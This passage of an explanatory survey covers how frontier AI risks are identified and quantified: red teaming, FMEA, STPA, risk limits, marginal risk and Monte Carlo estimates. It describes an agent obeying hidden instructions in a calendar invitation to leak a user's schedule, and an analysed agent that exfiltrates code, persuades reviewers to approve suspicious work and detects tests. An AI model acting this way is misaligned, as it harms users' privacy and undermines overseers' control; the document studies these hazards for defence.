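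Records of past accidents are another source of known risks, but an incomplete one. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports, so the databases may contain the most publicized incidents and miss more frequent or more serious ones. They also cite a warning that a long, tidy list of risks can look complete when it isn't.

### Open-ended red teaming

In red teaming, experts probe a system for weaknesses, often with a set target, such as getting a chatbot to explain how to make a bomb. In open-ended red teaming, they probe a model for dangers that nobody has listed in advance. Campos and colleagues want both the developer's staff and outsiders to do this open-ended probing.

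The team looking for hazards needs enough expertise to recognise them, a method for exploring the model systematically, and adequate time, money and access. Access matters because a team that can only use the public chatbot sees only what gets past the product's filters. The developer should also promise not to interfere with or suppress the outsiders' findings. Campos and colleagues don't specify how many weeks or what kind of access would be adequate, so a developer could meet these conditions while providing little of either.

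A red team may report far more oddities than anyone can study in depth, so Campos and colleagues suggest sorting them in stages. Reviewers look at each finding briefly, then examine more thoroughly any that seem significant. If a finding turns out to be a new and severe risk, the developer works out step by step how it could lead to harm. In the early stages, reviewers can draw a fishbone diagram, with the unwanted event at the head and its possible causes as the bones. For the calendar leak, the bones might include the wording of the event's title, the agent's instructions, and an email tool that accepts any text.

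Some findings change the developer's picture of a risk it already knew about. Campos and colleagues give the example of long context windows, which let a model take in a large amount of text at once. Suppose a developer assumes that a model could help with a biological weapon only by using what it learned in training. The developer would then test the model's knowledge, and perhaps remove dangerous material from the training data. But if the context window is long enough, a user can paste in many technical papers, and the model can learn from them while in use. The developer now has to repeat its tests with such papers supplied, and removing dangerous material from the training data protects less than it seemed to.

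Few companies' policies commit to this kind of search in any detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's commitment to open-ended red teaming by third parties at 10%, because the company mentioned a "strong network" of outside experts but no explicit process for finding new kinds of risk.

A good red team can show that a danger exists but can't rule one out. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) note in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that a model may still have a dangerous ability that testers failed to draw out. They add that more capable models are harder to red-team because they can detect a test and adapt to it.

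### Failure modes and effects analysis

Red teamers probe the model, but the calendar leak also depended on the tools and people around it. Safety engineers have structured methods for examining a whole system. One of the oldest is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which dates from the 1940s. The analyst goes through each part or step of a system, works out how it could fail, and predicts the effects.

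Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, set out the usual scoring. Each failure gets a score from 1 to 10 for severity, another for how often it is likely to occur, and a third for how hard it is to detect. The analyst multiplies the three to get a risk priority number and deals with the highest numbers first. For the calendar agent, the table might look like this (the scores are invented):

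| Function | Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List events | Misses an event | Double booking | 3 | 4 | 3 | 36 |
| Change an event | Deletes it instead | People miss the meeting | 6 | 2 | 4 | 48 |
| Send emails | Sends nothing | Bob turns up at noon | 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 |

Multiplying the scores can rank a severe hazard below a minor one. A leak that ruins somebody's career might score 10 for severity but only 2 for each of the other two factors. Its priority would then be 40, well below that of Bob's wasted trip.

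FMEA would cover the leak if an analyst added "email reveals too much" as a fourth row, but going through the parts one at a time does little to help the analyst think of it. The danger comes from connecting the calendar, which is supposed to return event titles, to the email tool, which is supposed to send whatever text it receives.

### STPA

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding unsafe interactions between people, software and controls, including those in which every part works as designed. It has four steps:

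1. The analyst lists the losses that people want to avoid, and the states of the system that could lead to them. The calendar user wants to avoid losing privacy, and the colleagues want to avoid missing a change of plan.
2. The analyst draws a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom, and what feedback comes back. The user instructs the agent, the agent operates the calendar and email tools, and the tools report back to the agent.
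3. The analyst works out how each command could be unsafe, using four standard prompts.
4. For each unsafe command, the analyst works out why somebody or something might give it, or why a safe command might not take effect.

For the agent's command to email the attendees, the third step might produce this:

| Prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| The command is missing | The agent moves the meeting and tells nobody |
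| The command itself does harm | The email mentions the medical appointment |
| The timing or order is wrong | The agent emails Bob before the user has agreed to the new time |
| The command lasts too long or stops too soon | The agent goes on proposing new times after Bob has accepted one |

The second prompt leads fairly directly to the leak. In the fourth step, the analyst might find that the agent could see the event's title, considered it polite to give a reason, and asked the user to approve the new time but not the wording of the email.

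Doshi and colleagues turned the results of such an analysis into rules that separate software could enforce, such as that no email may contain details private to anyone but its recipient. They built a mathematical model of the system and had a program search it for sequences of steps that broke the rules. The program quickly found leaks when the rules were not enforced, but found none among the sequences it explored once they were. The result depends on private information being labelled correctly, and the team had not yet built the enforcement software for real agents.

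Rismani and colleagues tried FMEA and STPA on the same text-to-image generator. Each method identified 22 possible problems at the stage where engineers prepare the training data. Both revealed that a filter for removing foreign languages might also remove new English words, which often come from marginalised groups. Only STPA revealed problems between teams, such as the responsible-AI team sending its filtering requirements to the product team too late. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the same person led both analyses and could have carried ideas from one to the other, and nobody on the team had ten years' experience in safety engineering.

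### STPA applied to frontier AI

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that AI companies' frameworks mention workshops, expert discussions and forecasting, but no systematic method for finding hazards. To see what such a method could add, Mylius applied STPA to a hypothetical AI agent that runs experiments inside an AI company and might try to send the company's secret code to outsiders. Other researchers had sketched an argument that monitoring and human review could keep such an agent safe.

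For one hazard, Mylius traced four unsafe commands to possible causes, several of which had little to do with the model's abilities. The agent might persuade a human reviewer to approve suspicious work. Security staff might notice a theft but lack the authority to shut the agent down while research managers were waiting for results. A bug might disable a safeguard without anyone noticing, because nothing confirmed that it had worked. The misleading valve indicator at Three Mile Island was a similar flaw.

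Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured methods may miss. This seems right, but the exercise is weak evidence for it. The analysis covered an imaginary system. The earlier safety argument was also bound to have gaps, because it was a sketch that its writers never intended to be exhaustive. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes.

Mylius cites a pilot study at Google that gives more persuasive evidence about how much work the analysis takes. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in one of Google's services, and an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But the study was about keeping the service running, so it offers limited evidence about catastrophic risk. Mylius recommends a similar trial at an AI company that would count the new hazards found and the hours spent.

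Language models could reduce the effort STPA takes, since it breaks the analysis into small tasks, but they would also add hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool for doing STPA. The hazards the paper identifies include a falsified system description that steers the analysis and a report issued with unresolved errors.

### Aspect-oriented hazard analysis

Wisakanto and colleagues designed their method for general-purpose AI. The analyst starts from four kinds of aspect. Capabilities are what the system can do, and domain knowledge is the information it has on particular subjects. Affordances are the tools, connections and permissions that let it act. Impact domains are where harm could occur, such as people's privacy or the power grid. The method divides each kind into finer levels, down to individual hazards.

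The analyst then looks at the aspects in several ways:

- **One at a time.** The analyst imagines a single aspect at its highest plausible level while the rest stay the same. If the calendar agent could email anybody in the world, a leak could reach clients and journalists.
- **Competence and incompetence.** An agent that is very good at persuasion might pressure junior colleagues into giving up their evenings. An agent that doesn't realise "STD treatment" is private causes the original leak.
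- **In pairs.** Reading the calendar and sending email are each fairly harmless, but together they allow private details to escape.

The analyst next traces how a hazard could lead to harm, working both forwards and backwards. Suppose a stranger sends the user a meeting invitation with instructions for the agent hidden in it. Tracing forwards, the analyst sees that the agent could mistake the hidden text for a command and email the user's schedule to the stranger, who would then know when the house is empty. (This is adapted from an example in which Wisakanto and colleagues trace the effects of a doctored document.) Tracing backwards, the analyst starts with a burglary and works out how the burglar could have learned the schedule. This leads to the invitation, but also to simpler routes, such as the agent telling anyone who asks for a meeting that the user is away until Friday.

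Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. They still cannot cover everything, because 30 aspects produce 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. For groups of three or more, they recommend collecting known threats and thinking up new ones instead of trying every combination, so the analyst again relies on lists and brainstorming.

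### No list can be complete

One objection to all these methods is that nobody can list every way a general-purpose system might fail in an open world. An analyst can work through the calendar agent's three tools in an afternoon, but customers give a frontier model tools that its developer has never heard of.

This makes each method harder to apply. FMEA requires a list of parts or functions, and Touzet and colleagues point out that a model's learned inner workings don't supply one. STPA requires a diagram of who controls what, and that diagram changes with every customer. Doshi and colleagues consider only single-task agents because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for general-purpose ones.

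Supporters of these methods mostly accept the objection. Wisakanto and colleagues say it is impossible to list all the ways AI could cause harm. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), Koessler and Schuett review ten techniques from other industries and conclude that the techniques will "certainly not be sufficient" for catastrophic AI risks, but that companies should use them anyway. Nuclear engineers never had a complete list of hazards either, but their operating record gives them a rough idea of how much is missing.

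A developer can't examine every hazard, so one approach is to start with those that could do the most damage. Mylius suggests concentrating on hazards that already worry experts, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the risk repository, now surveys experts on which risks they expect to cause the most severe harm. This is sensible, but it only ranks hazards that somebody has already thought of.

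A developer can also keep repeating the search. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice has developers of the most capable models go through the whole process, starting with identifying risks, before each major release or update. Repetition would catch a change like the longer context window if somebody looks before a user exploits it. It works much less well for a hazard that first appears as a catastrophe. If a month of searching finds nothing new, the developer can't tell whether the model is safe or the team looked in the wrong places.

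The most promising approach is to start from the harm, as STPA and backward tracing do, because there are far fewer kinds of harm than ways to cause them. A rule that blocks private details from leaving by email works whether the cause is an agent's mistake, a malicious invitation or something nobody has imagined. But the rule works because software can check it, at least when the private details are labelled correctly. The equivalent for a frontier model might be that it must never help anyone build a biological weapon. No software can check that reliably, because the same answer might help either a student or a terrorist.

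Engineers also protect against unexpected events by building in a margin, which means making a system stronger than strictly necessary. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists this among its strategies for AI systems. For a frontier model, it could mean stricter safeguards than the known hazards require. But nobody can work out how large the margin should be without some idea of how bad the undiscovered hazards are.

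## How much risk is acceptable, and who should decide?

After listing its hazards, a developer must decide how much risk is too much. Campos and colleagues want it to write down a risk tolerance, a level of risk that it must not exceed, in one of two forms. They prefer a limit on the probability of a given amount of harm, such as at most a 1% chance per year of $1 billion in damage. Where nobody can sensibly quantify the harm, the developer can instead limit the probability of a specific scenario. Their example is at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

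The scenario form is easier to write but vaguer. "Damage to critical infrastructure" could mean a substation that fails for an hour or a national blackout that lasts for weeks.

Either form also needs a scope. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that a limit has to specify which scenarios count, over what period and where, and what counts as a model causing harm. A yearly limit suits a company's business cycle but could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. A limit that covered only direct effects would include an attack carried out with a model's help but not the harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

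### Limits in nuclear power and elsewhere

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tried out a set of safety goals in 1983 and adopted them in 1986. The general aim is that living near a nuclear plant should not add significantly to anyone's risk of death, and that nuclear power should be no more dangerous to society than competing ways of generating electricity, chiefly coal.

Two numerical goals support this aim. The first is that, for an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. Accidents killed roughly one American in 2,000 each year, so the limit came to about one in 2 million per year. The second applies the same 0.1% limit to cancer deaths over a wider area, which extended 50 miles from the plant in the 1983 version. The NRC uses the goals mainly to judge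 whether nuclear plants in general need new safety requirements.

British nuclear regulators use two limits. A plant that exposes a member of the public to a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million per year is broadly acceptable. In between, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An operator whose plant poses a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year must therefore still fit a cheap valve that would halve the risk.

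Unlike a simple ceiling, the British rule gives a company a reason to keep improving once it is just below the ceiling. Critics call the rule vague and say that it stifles innovation.

Koessler and colleagues found that regulators mainly set risk limits by looking at risks people already accept, such as driving, by copying other industries, or by weighing costs against benefits. Most seem to copy other industries, and many have ended up with the same limit of one in a million per year for an individual's risk of death.

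Industries and countries agree much less about disasters. The acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for tunnels and fixed installations in Switzerland. An AI company that wanted to follow other industries could therefore choose between figures that differ by a factor of 100,000.

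Weighing costs and benefits directly is also difficult. Maritime regulators looked to aviation to work out how much benefit should outweigh one death, measuring benefit by company revenue. For AI, revenue would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery.

### What the proposed limits add up to

A yearly limit can sound stricter than it is. If the chance of a disaster is *p* each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* years is:

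1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 10% yearly chance of damage to critical infrastructure, the chance of at least one such event in ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Campos and colleagues give the 10% figure only as an illustration, but it would be a very loose limit.

If each of five developers is allowed to run a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster, and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes a disaster in a given year is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%.

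| Yearly limit for each developer | One developer over ten years | Five developers over one year | Five developers over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 41% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The developers' risks may not be independent. If all five models shared a flaw that could only make them fail together, the yearly chance of a disaster would stay at 1%, but the disaster would involve five models instead of one.

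To keep the total risk at 1% per year, each of five independent developers would have to stay below about 0.2%. A company can't work out its share without knowing how many others there are and how much risk they are taking, which is a practical reason for someone other than the companies to set the limit.

Campos and colleagues also suggest that a developer treat its risk tolerance as a budget and divide it among the model's capabilities. With a budget of 1% per year, it might allow 0.6 percentage points for cyberattacks, 0.3 for biological weapons and 0.1 for loss of control (these figures are invented). A company that wanted a better coding model could give cyberattacks a larger share, but would have to accept less risk elsewhere.

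The American space industry made a similar change. It used to limit the risk from each of three hazards of a rocket launch to 30 in a million: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It then switched to a limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total hardly changed, but a launch company could now offset more of one hazard with less of another.

*CENTRY* (2026) proposes a budget that limits the risk from each component of an AI system, and defines risk as expected harm. This definition makes risks easy to add up but, as Kaplan and Garrick pointed out, it treats a small chance of a catastrophe like a larger chance of a minor accident.

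The three launch hazards all injure people, so one scale can cover them, but AI risks include financial losses, deaths, discrimination and loss of public trust. Ziosi and colleagues report in their 2026 survey of open problems that companies' frameworks tend to judge each risk separately and that it is unclear how to combine them. It is also unsettled whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. A risk budget may also imply that the company is entitled to use all of it, unless something like the British rule requires the company to keep reducing the risk.

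### Using risk limits to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues consider risk limits more principled than the capability thresholds that most AI companies use, but much harder to apply reliably, so they recommend using the limits to help set the thresholds. A company first decides how much risk it will accept. It then works out how a capability could lead to harm, and sets the capability threshold at the level where it estimates the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards. Day-to-day decisions then depend mainly on capability tests, which a later section describes.

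One argument for this is that a company that sets its thresholds for hacking and persuasion separately might accept a hundred times more risk from one than from the other without noticing. A limit fixed in advance also makes it harder for the company to see the estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable.

Explicit limits could loosen some thresholds and tighten others. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that harm was. A threshold may be too strict if, for example, the people who would misuse the capability can't get access to the model.

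The main argument against risk limits is that risk estimates are poor, partly because the information is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. A company that can't change the limit also has an incentive to lower its risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing each estimate among several assessors so that none of them controls the result. For a biological attack, one might estimate how much the model helps with acquiring the agent, and another how much it helps with releasing it.

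They want risk limits to inform decisions but not determine them, because the estimates are unreliable. A company that exceeded a limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) similarly proposes several categories of expected harm, with the response to each fixed in advance.

The compromise leaves companies a lot of discretion. Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that it found allowed too much risk, if the capability was very useful or there were good reasons to distrust the estimate. Campos and colleagues are stricter, and would halt development until the safeguards were adequate. Their rule is harder to evade, but a company that followed it could still approve a dangerous model if the risk estimate was wrong. Early estimates of reactor risk were wrong by enormous factors.

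### Who should set the limit?

Campos et al. and Koessler et al. agree that regulators should ultimately set the limit. Campos et al. specify that the process should be democratically legitimate, and cite aviation's billion-hour limit as a precedent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, takes a similar view. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) states that deciding which risks are worth the benefits requires "inclusive public discourse". It is harder to settle what should happen until regulators act.

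At the Seoul summit in 2024, 27 countries and the EU announced that they intended to define thresholds for severe AI risks, and 16 companies promised to set out their own. Some legislatures have since defined how severe a catastrophe must be, but not what probability of one is acceptable. For example, Jackson and colleagues note that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to assess risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

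In the meantime, Campos and colleagues want developers to set and document their own risk tolerance, consult the public, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave each of the 12 companies it assessed a score below 25% for defining a risk tolerance that outsiders could verify. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Anthropic used capability thresholds as its upper bound on acceptable risk, did not explain how it had chosen them, and said it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold".

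Another option is to prohibit some risks outright. Jackson and colleagues trace this idea to treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat certain risks as intolerable at any level. The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI on similar grounds, and the Global Call for AI Red Lines campaigns for clear, verifiable limits on risks that everyone would find unacceptable.

A ban removes the need to set an acceptable probability of harm if people can simply refrain from the banned act, such as laying a landmine. Bans are much less useful against outcomes that nobody fully controls. If the rule is that a model must never help a terrorist, someone still has to decide how sure the developer must be of that before releasing it, which means setting a limit on probability. Bans therefore suit developers' own actions better, such as training a model specifically to design weapons.

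In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the University of California, Berkeley, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) take a broader view of what might be intolerable. Their November 2024 draft covered dangerous capabilities that people might misuse. After consulting experts, they added harms that could build up gradually, such as large-scale discrimination and economic disruption from automation.

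Raman and colleagues recommend thresholds with a margin of safety, set through deliberation among many groups. They would rather have "good, not perfect" thresholds now than wait for better data. They are more sceptical of numerical risk estimates than Koessler and colleagues, because an estimate for a rare or novel catastrophe may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. They would therefore combine estimates with qualitative judgments.

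A drawback of their broad approach is that their definition of intolerable risk includes severe harm from "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". People disagree deeply about which alterations are unwelcome, so it matters even more who decides.

### Counting only the added risk

Companies can avoid the question of total risk by measuring marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. This is often sensible, since a chatbot that repeats what any search engine would find adds very little risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. But it warns that a comparison at the time of release doesn't show how much harm could follow, partly because users can later weaken the model's safeguards.

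Koessler and colleagues add that the increase should be stated in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts two baselines for measuring the risk a new model adds. A pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, excludes modern AI, while a post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available. Suppose the yearly chance of some attack was 1% in 2023, and each of ten successive models adds half a percentage point. A company that allows an increase of up to one point over existing models would approve all ten, and the yearly chance would reach 6%. The third model would exceed the same limit if the company measured from 2023.

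The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges this problem, which it calls "risk creep". It also says a fixed baseline could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals used weaker safeguards. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

Some companies have gone further and compared themselves with competitors. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that the frameworks of at least six companies referred to such comparisons in some form: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. From October 2024, it could also consider loosening them if a competitor had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar provision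 in April 2025. Both companies promised to remain more protective than the competitor. OpenAI also said it would announce any such change, and Anthropic said it would press for regulation.

The companies' reasoning has some force. If an equally capable model with weaker safeguards is already available, attackers can use that one, and strict safeguards on a second model may cost a lot and protect hardly anyone. But Williams and colleagues identify several ways in which total risk could still rise:

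- The company may misjudge its competitor's model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not yet determined whether its own model had passed a threshold, and it would know much less about anyone else's.
- Some harms grow with the number of users. If two popular chatbots give dangerous health advice instead of one, more people will receive it.
- Someone could combine two models with different strengths to do more harm than either could do alone.

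A single reckless release could also give every other company a reason to lower its safeguards at the same time. Promising to be more protective than the competitor doesn't prevent this, because the least careful company still sets the standard. A regulator would be unlikely to let an airline cut safety measures because a rival had a worse safety record. European transport regulators also use comparisons, but they require a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art.

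*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the concept of marginal risk has come to justify unacceptable risk-taking. In an example adapted from the discussion there, three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 99.2%. If one developer quit, it would still be 96%, so each could truthfully report that it adds only about three percentage points to the risk.

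Marginal risk is still useful for judging what one model contributes, as long as the baseline is fixed and there is a separate limit on total risk. No single company can enforce that limit. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

### The charge of "safety revisionism"

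Khlaaf and Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI companies have borrowed the language of safety engineering while weakening its substance. They call this "safety revisionism" and worry most about its effect on military systems.

In traditional safety engineering, society first decides how much risk it will accept, and this determines a threshold. At the strictest of the standard safety levels, for example, a protective system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Engineers then write a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to show that the system meets the threshold. Google DeepMind's framework instead described using a safety case to set a target for how robust safeguards should be. Khlaaf and Myers West object that this confuses choosing a standard with showing that a system meets it. They also complain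 that companies promise to avoid a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining one or stating how unlikely it must be.

Their argument about who decides draws on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy the technical expert's job ends with measuring the risk, and that letting experts also decide how much risk is acceptable is a sign of autocracy. By that standard, AI companies have taken a decision that belongs to the public and used fears of an arms race with China to justify it.

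The best reply is that governments have not set a limit, so a company that releases a model has to choose one, if only implicitly. Experts can also propose a limit without imposing it, as Starr did when he recommended an upper bound for nuclear power of about one death per 10,000 people per year. The companies also could not simply adopt the engineers' failure rates, because they lack the data to show that a model meets them, and an invented figure would be misleading too.

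This reply explains why the companies' thresholds lack numbers, but it doesn't justify lowering safeguards in response to a competitor doing so, or calling something a safety case when there is no agreed standard for it to meet.

Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they dismiss dangerous AI capabilities as speculative. By September 2026, according to Jackson and colleagues, language models had rapidly developed capabilities that included finding software vulnerabilities and carrying out complex plans autonomously. But the complaint about weak standards doesn't depend on doubting the danger, since the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worries about human extinction, makes much the same one. Its *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that the companies' frameworks fail to meet even the basic expectations of risk assessment in mature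 fields, where the worst possible accident is far less severe and the system under assessment can't subvert the assessment.

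## Can the risk from an AI model be estimated in numbers?

To compare a model with a risk limit, a developer needs an estimate of the risk, but usually has a test score instead. Suppose a model solves 60% of the puzzles in a hacking test. That score doesn't measure how many criminals would use the model, whom they would attack, how well the victims defend themselves, or how much a successful attack would cost. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat capability scores as inputs to a risk estimate, which has to be in units of likelihood and harm, such as deaths or dollars per year.

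A higher score doesn't always mean a much higher risk. A model that writes better code could make many more ransom attempts succeed if most now fail because the criminals write bad code, but it will change little if most fail because the criminals can't collect the money safely.

### From a test score to a yearly loss

Suppose criminals launch 20 serious attacks a year on a country's hospitals, 2% of them succeed, and each success costs $50 million. The expected loss is:

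20 × 0.02 × $50 million = $20 million a year

Now suppose a new AI model leads to 30 attacks a year and raises the success rate to 5%:

30 × 0.05 × $50 million = $75 million a year

The model has added $55 million a year to the loss. Researchers call the help that AI gives attackers "uplift". The calculation also shows where a safeguard would help most. Bringing the success rate back down to 2% would cut the loss from $75 million to $30 million, while bringing the number of attacks back down to 20 would cut it only to $50 million.

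A limit on the probability of an event requires a different calculation. *Dark Speculation* (2025) uses a simple model from insurance, the compound Poisson process, in which the number of disasters in a year varies randomly around an average and each causes a loss of random size. If the average number of successful attacks per year is *m*, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e⁻ᵐ. In the hospital example, *m* rises from 0.4 to 1.5, so that chance rises from 33% to 78%.

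### Ranges and Monte Carlo simulation

Nobody would know those inputs exactly. An honest analyst would give a range for each one, wide enough to have a 90% chance of containing the true value:

| Input, with AI | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 30 | 15 to 60 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 2% to 12.5% |
| Loss per success | $50 million | $10 million to $250 million |

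Multiplying the three lowest figures gives $3 million a year, and multiplying the three highest gives almost $1.9 billion. That range is too wide if the inputs are independent, because all three are unlikely to be at the same extreme.

Monte Carlo simulation deals with this by brute force. A computer picks a random value for each input, choosing likely values more often than unlikely ones, and multiplies them. It does this perhaps 100,000 times and sorts the results. In this example, about 90% of the results would fall between $10 million and $540 million. (This assumes that each input follows a lognormal distribution, in which the true value is as likely to be double the central figure as half of it.)

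The median result is still $75 million, but the average is about $155 million because a few very expensive combinations raise it. An analyst who used only the central figures would underestimate the expected loss by about half.

### Asking experts for the missing numbers

Some inputs to a risk estimate come from records, such as past ransom payments. But no record shows how much a criminal's chances improve when an AI model can solve a given hacking puzzle, so analysts ask experts. Structured expert elicitation, which nuclear regulators also use, is a set of procedures for gathering their judgments while limiting the usual biases.

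In the Delphi method, experts make estimates separately, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a variant of this method. Experts study the question and write a first estimate in private. They then discuss it to share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording, without having to agree. Finally, they make a second private estimate, and the organisers combine the answers mathematically.

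For each quantity, an expert may give four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. For the success rate of the hospital attacks, an expert might answer 3%, 10%, 5% and 80%. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is supposed to make them less overconfident than asking them for a 90% range. The analyst then fits a probability curve to the answers and feeds it into the simulation.

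### Bayesian networks

The 5% success rate in the hospital example could itself be the result of several steps. Perhaps 40% of attackers get into the network, 50% of those get their malicious software to work, and 25% of those go on to extract a ransom:

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.05

Each figure after the first is conditional, meaning it applies only to attackers who completed the previous step. Using the success rate of all attackers at each step would be a mistake, because those who get past the first step are not a random sample.

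Suppose half of all criminal groups are skilled and succeed at any step 80% of the time, while the other half succeed only 20% of the time. Then 64% of the skilled groups and 4% of the unskilled ones complete two steps, or 34% of all groups. An analyst who assumed that the steps were independent would multiply the average success rate of 50% by itself and estimate only 25%.

A Bayesian network is a diagram that shows such dependencies. Each factor is a point, with arrows running to the factors it influences. Each factor also has a table giving the probability of its outcomes for every combination of influences on it. Here, arrows would run from "skill" to both steps. Analysts can update the probabilities as evidence arrives. A group that has completed the first step is 80% likely to be skilled, so its chance of completing the second rises from 50% to 68%. An AI model's ability can be a shared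 influence like skill, since a better model may help with several steps.

These networks grow quickly, since a factor with ten yes-or-no influences needs a table with 1,024 rows that someone must fill in. The arrows also can't form a loop, so an ordinary network can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to set cyber risk thresholds, with defences included as factors in the diagram, and they acknowledge both problems.

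### Linking a benchmark to one step of an attack

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the chance of success at one step of a cyberattack. They asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to develop and deploy working malware against a large American company if it had already got in through deceptive emails and had unrestricted use of an AI model. Professional forecasters in another study had put the chance without AI at 25%.

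The researchers described the AI model's ability using Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, each listed with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. They chose five puzzles, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours, and asked the experts to imagine, for each one, that it was the hardest the AI model could solve.

The experts thought that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%. If nothing else about the attack changed, the expected loss would be 1.2 to 1.4 times as high in the first case and 1.6 to 2.6 times as high in the second.

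This was a small pilot. Seven experts answered every question, and the researchers discarded answers from two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The online workshop allowed 15 minutes for each puzzle. Some participants felt that presenting the puzzles in order of difficulty nudged them towards higher estimates.

The researchers had split the experts into two groups, and the most useful result was that the groups disagreed. One group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a great deal. The other argued that real malware development is messier than solving puzzles. For a model that could solve the fourth puzzle, final estimates in the first group ranged from 55% to 60%, while both estimates in the second group were 33%. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more puzzles won't settle the disagreement,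 and that tests need to resemble real attacks more closely.

### Nine models of cyberattack

The nonprofit SaferAI then went from one step to nine complete attack scenarios. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, covered everything from amateur phishing to espionage by states. They followed the six steps of a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025): choose scenarios, build a model of each, estimate the risk without AI, choose indicators such as test scores, estimate how AI changes each part of the model, and combine the results. For each scenario:

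yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers split an attack's chance of success into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They based the figures for attacks without AI on incident data, case studies and expert review. To measure AI ability, they used Cybench and also BountyBench, which is based on real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them.

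Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, because the work took so much of their time. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. Each had to make 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them after a discussion. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five different cybersecurity experts.

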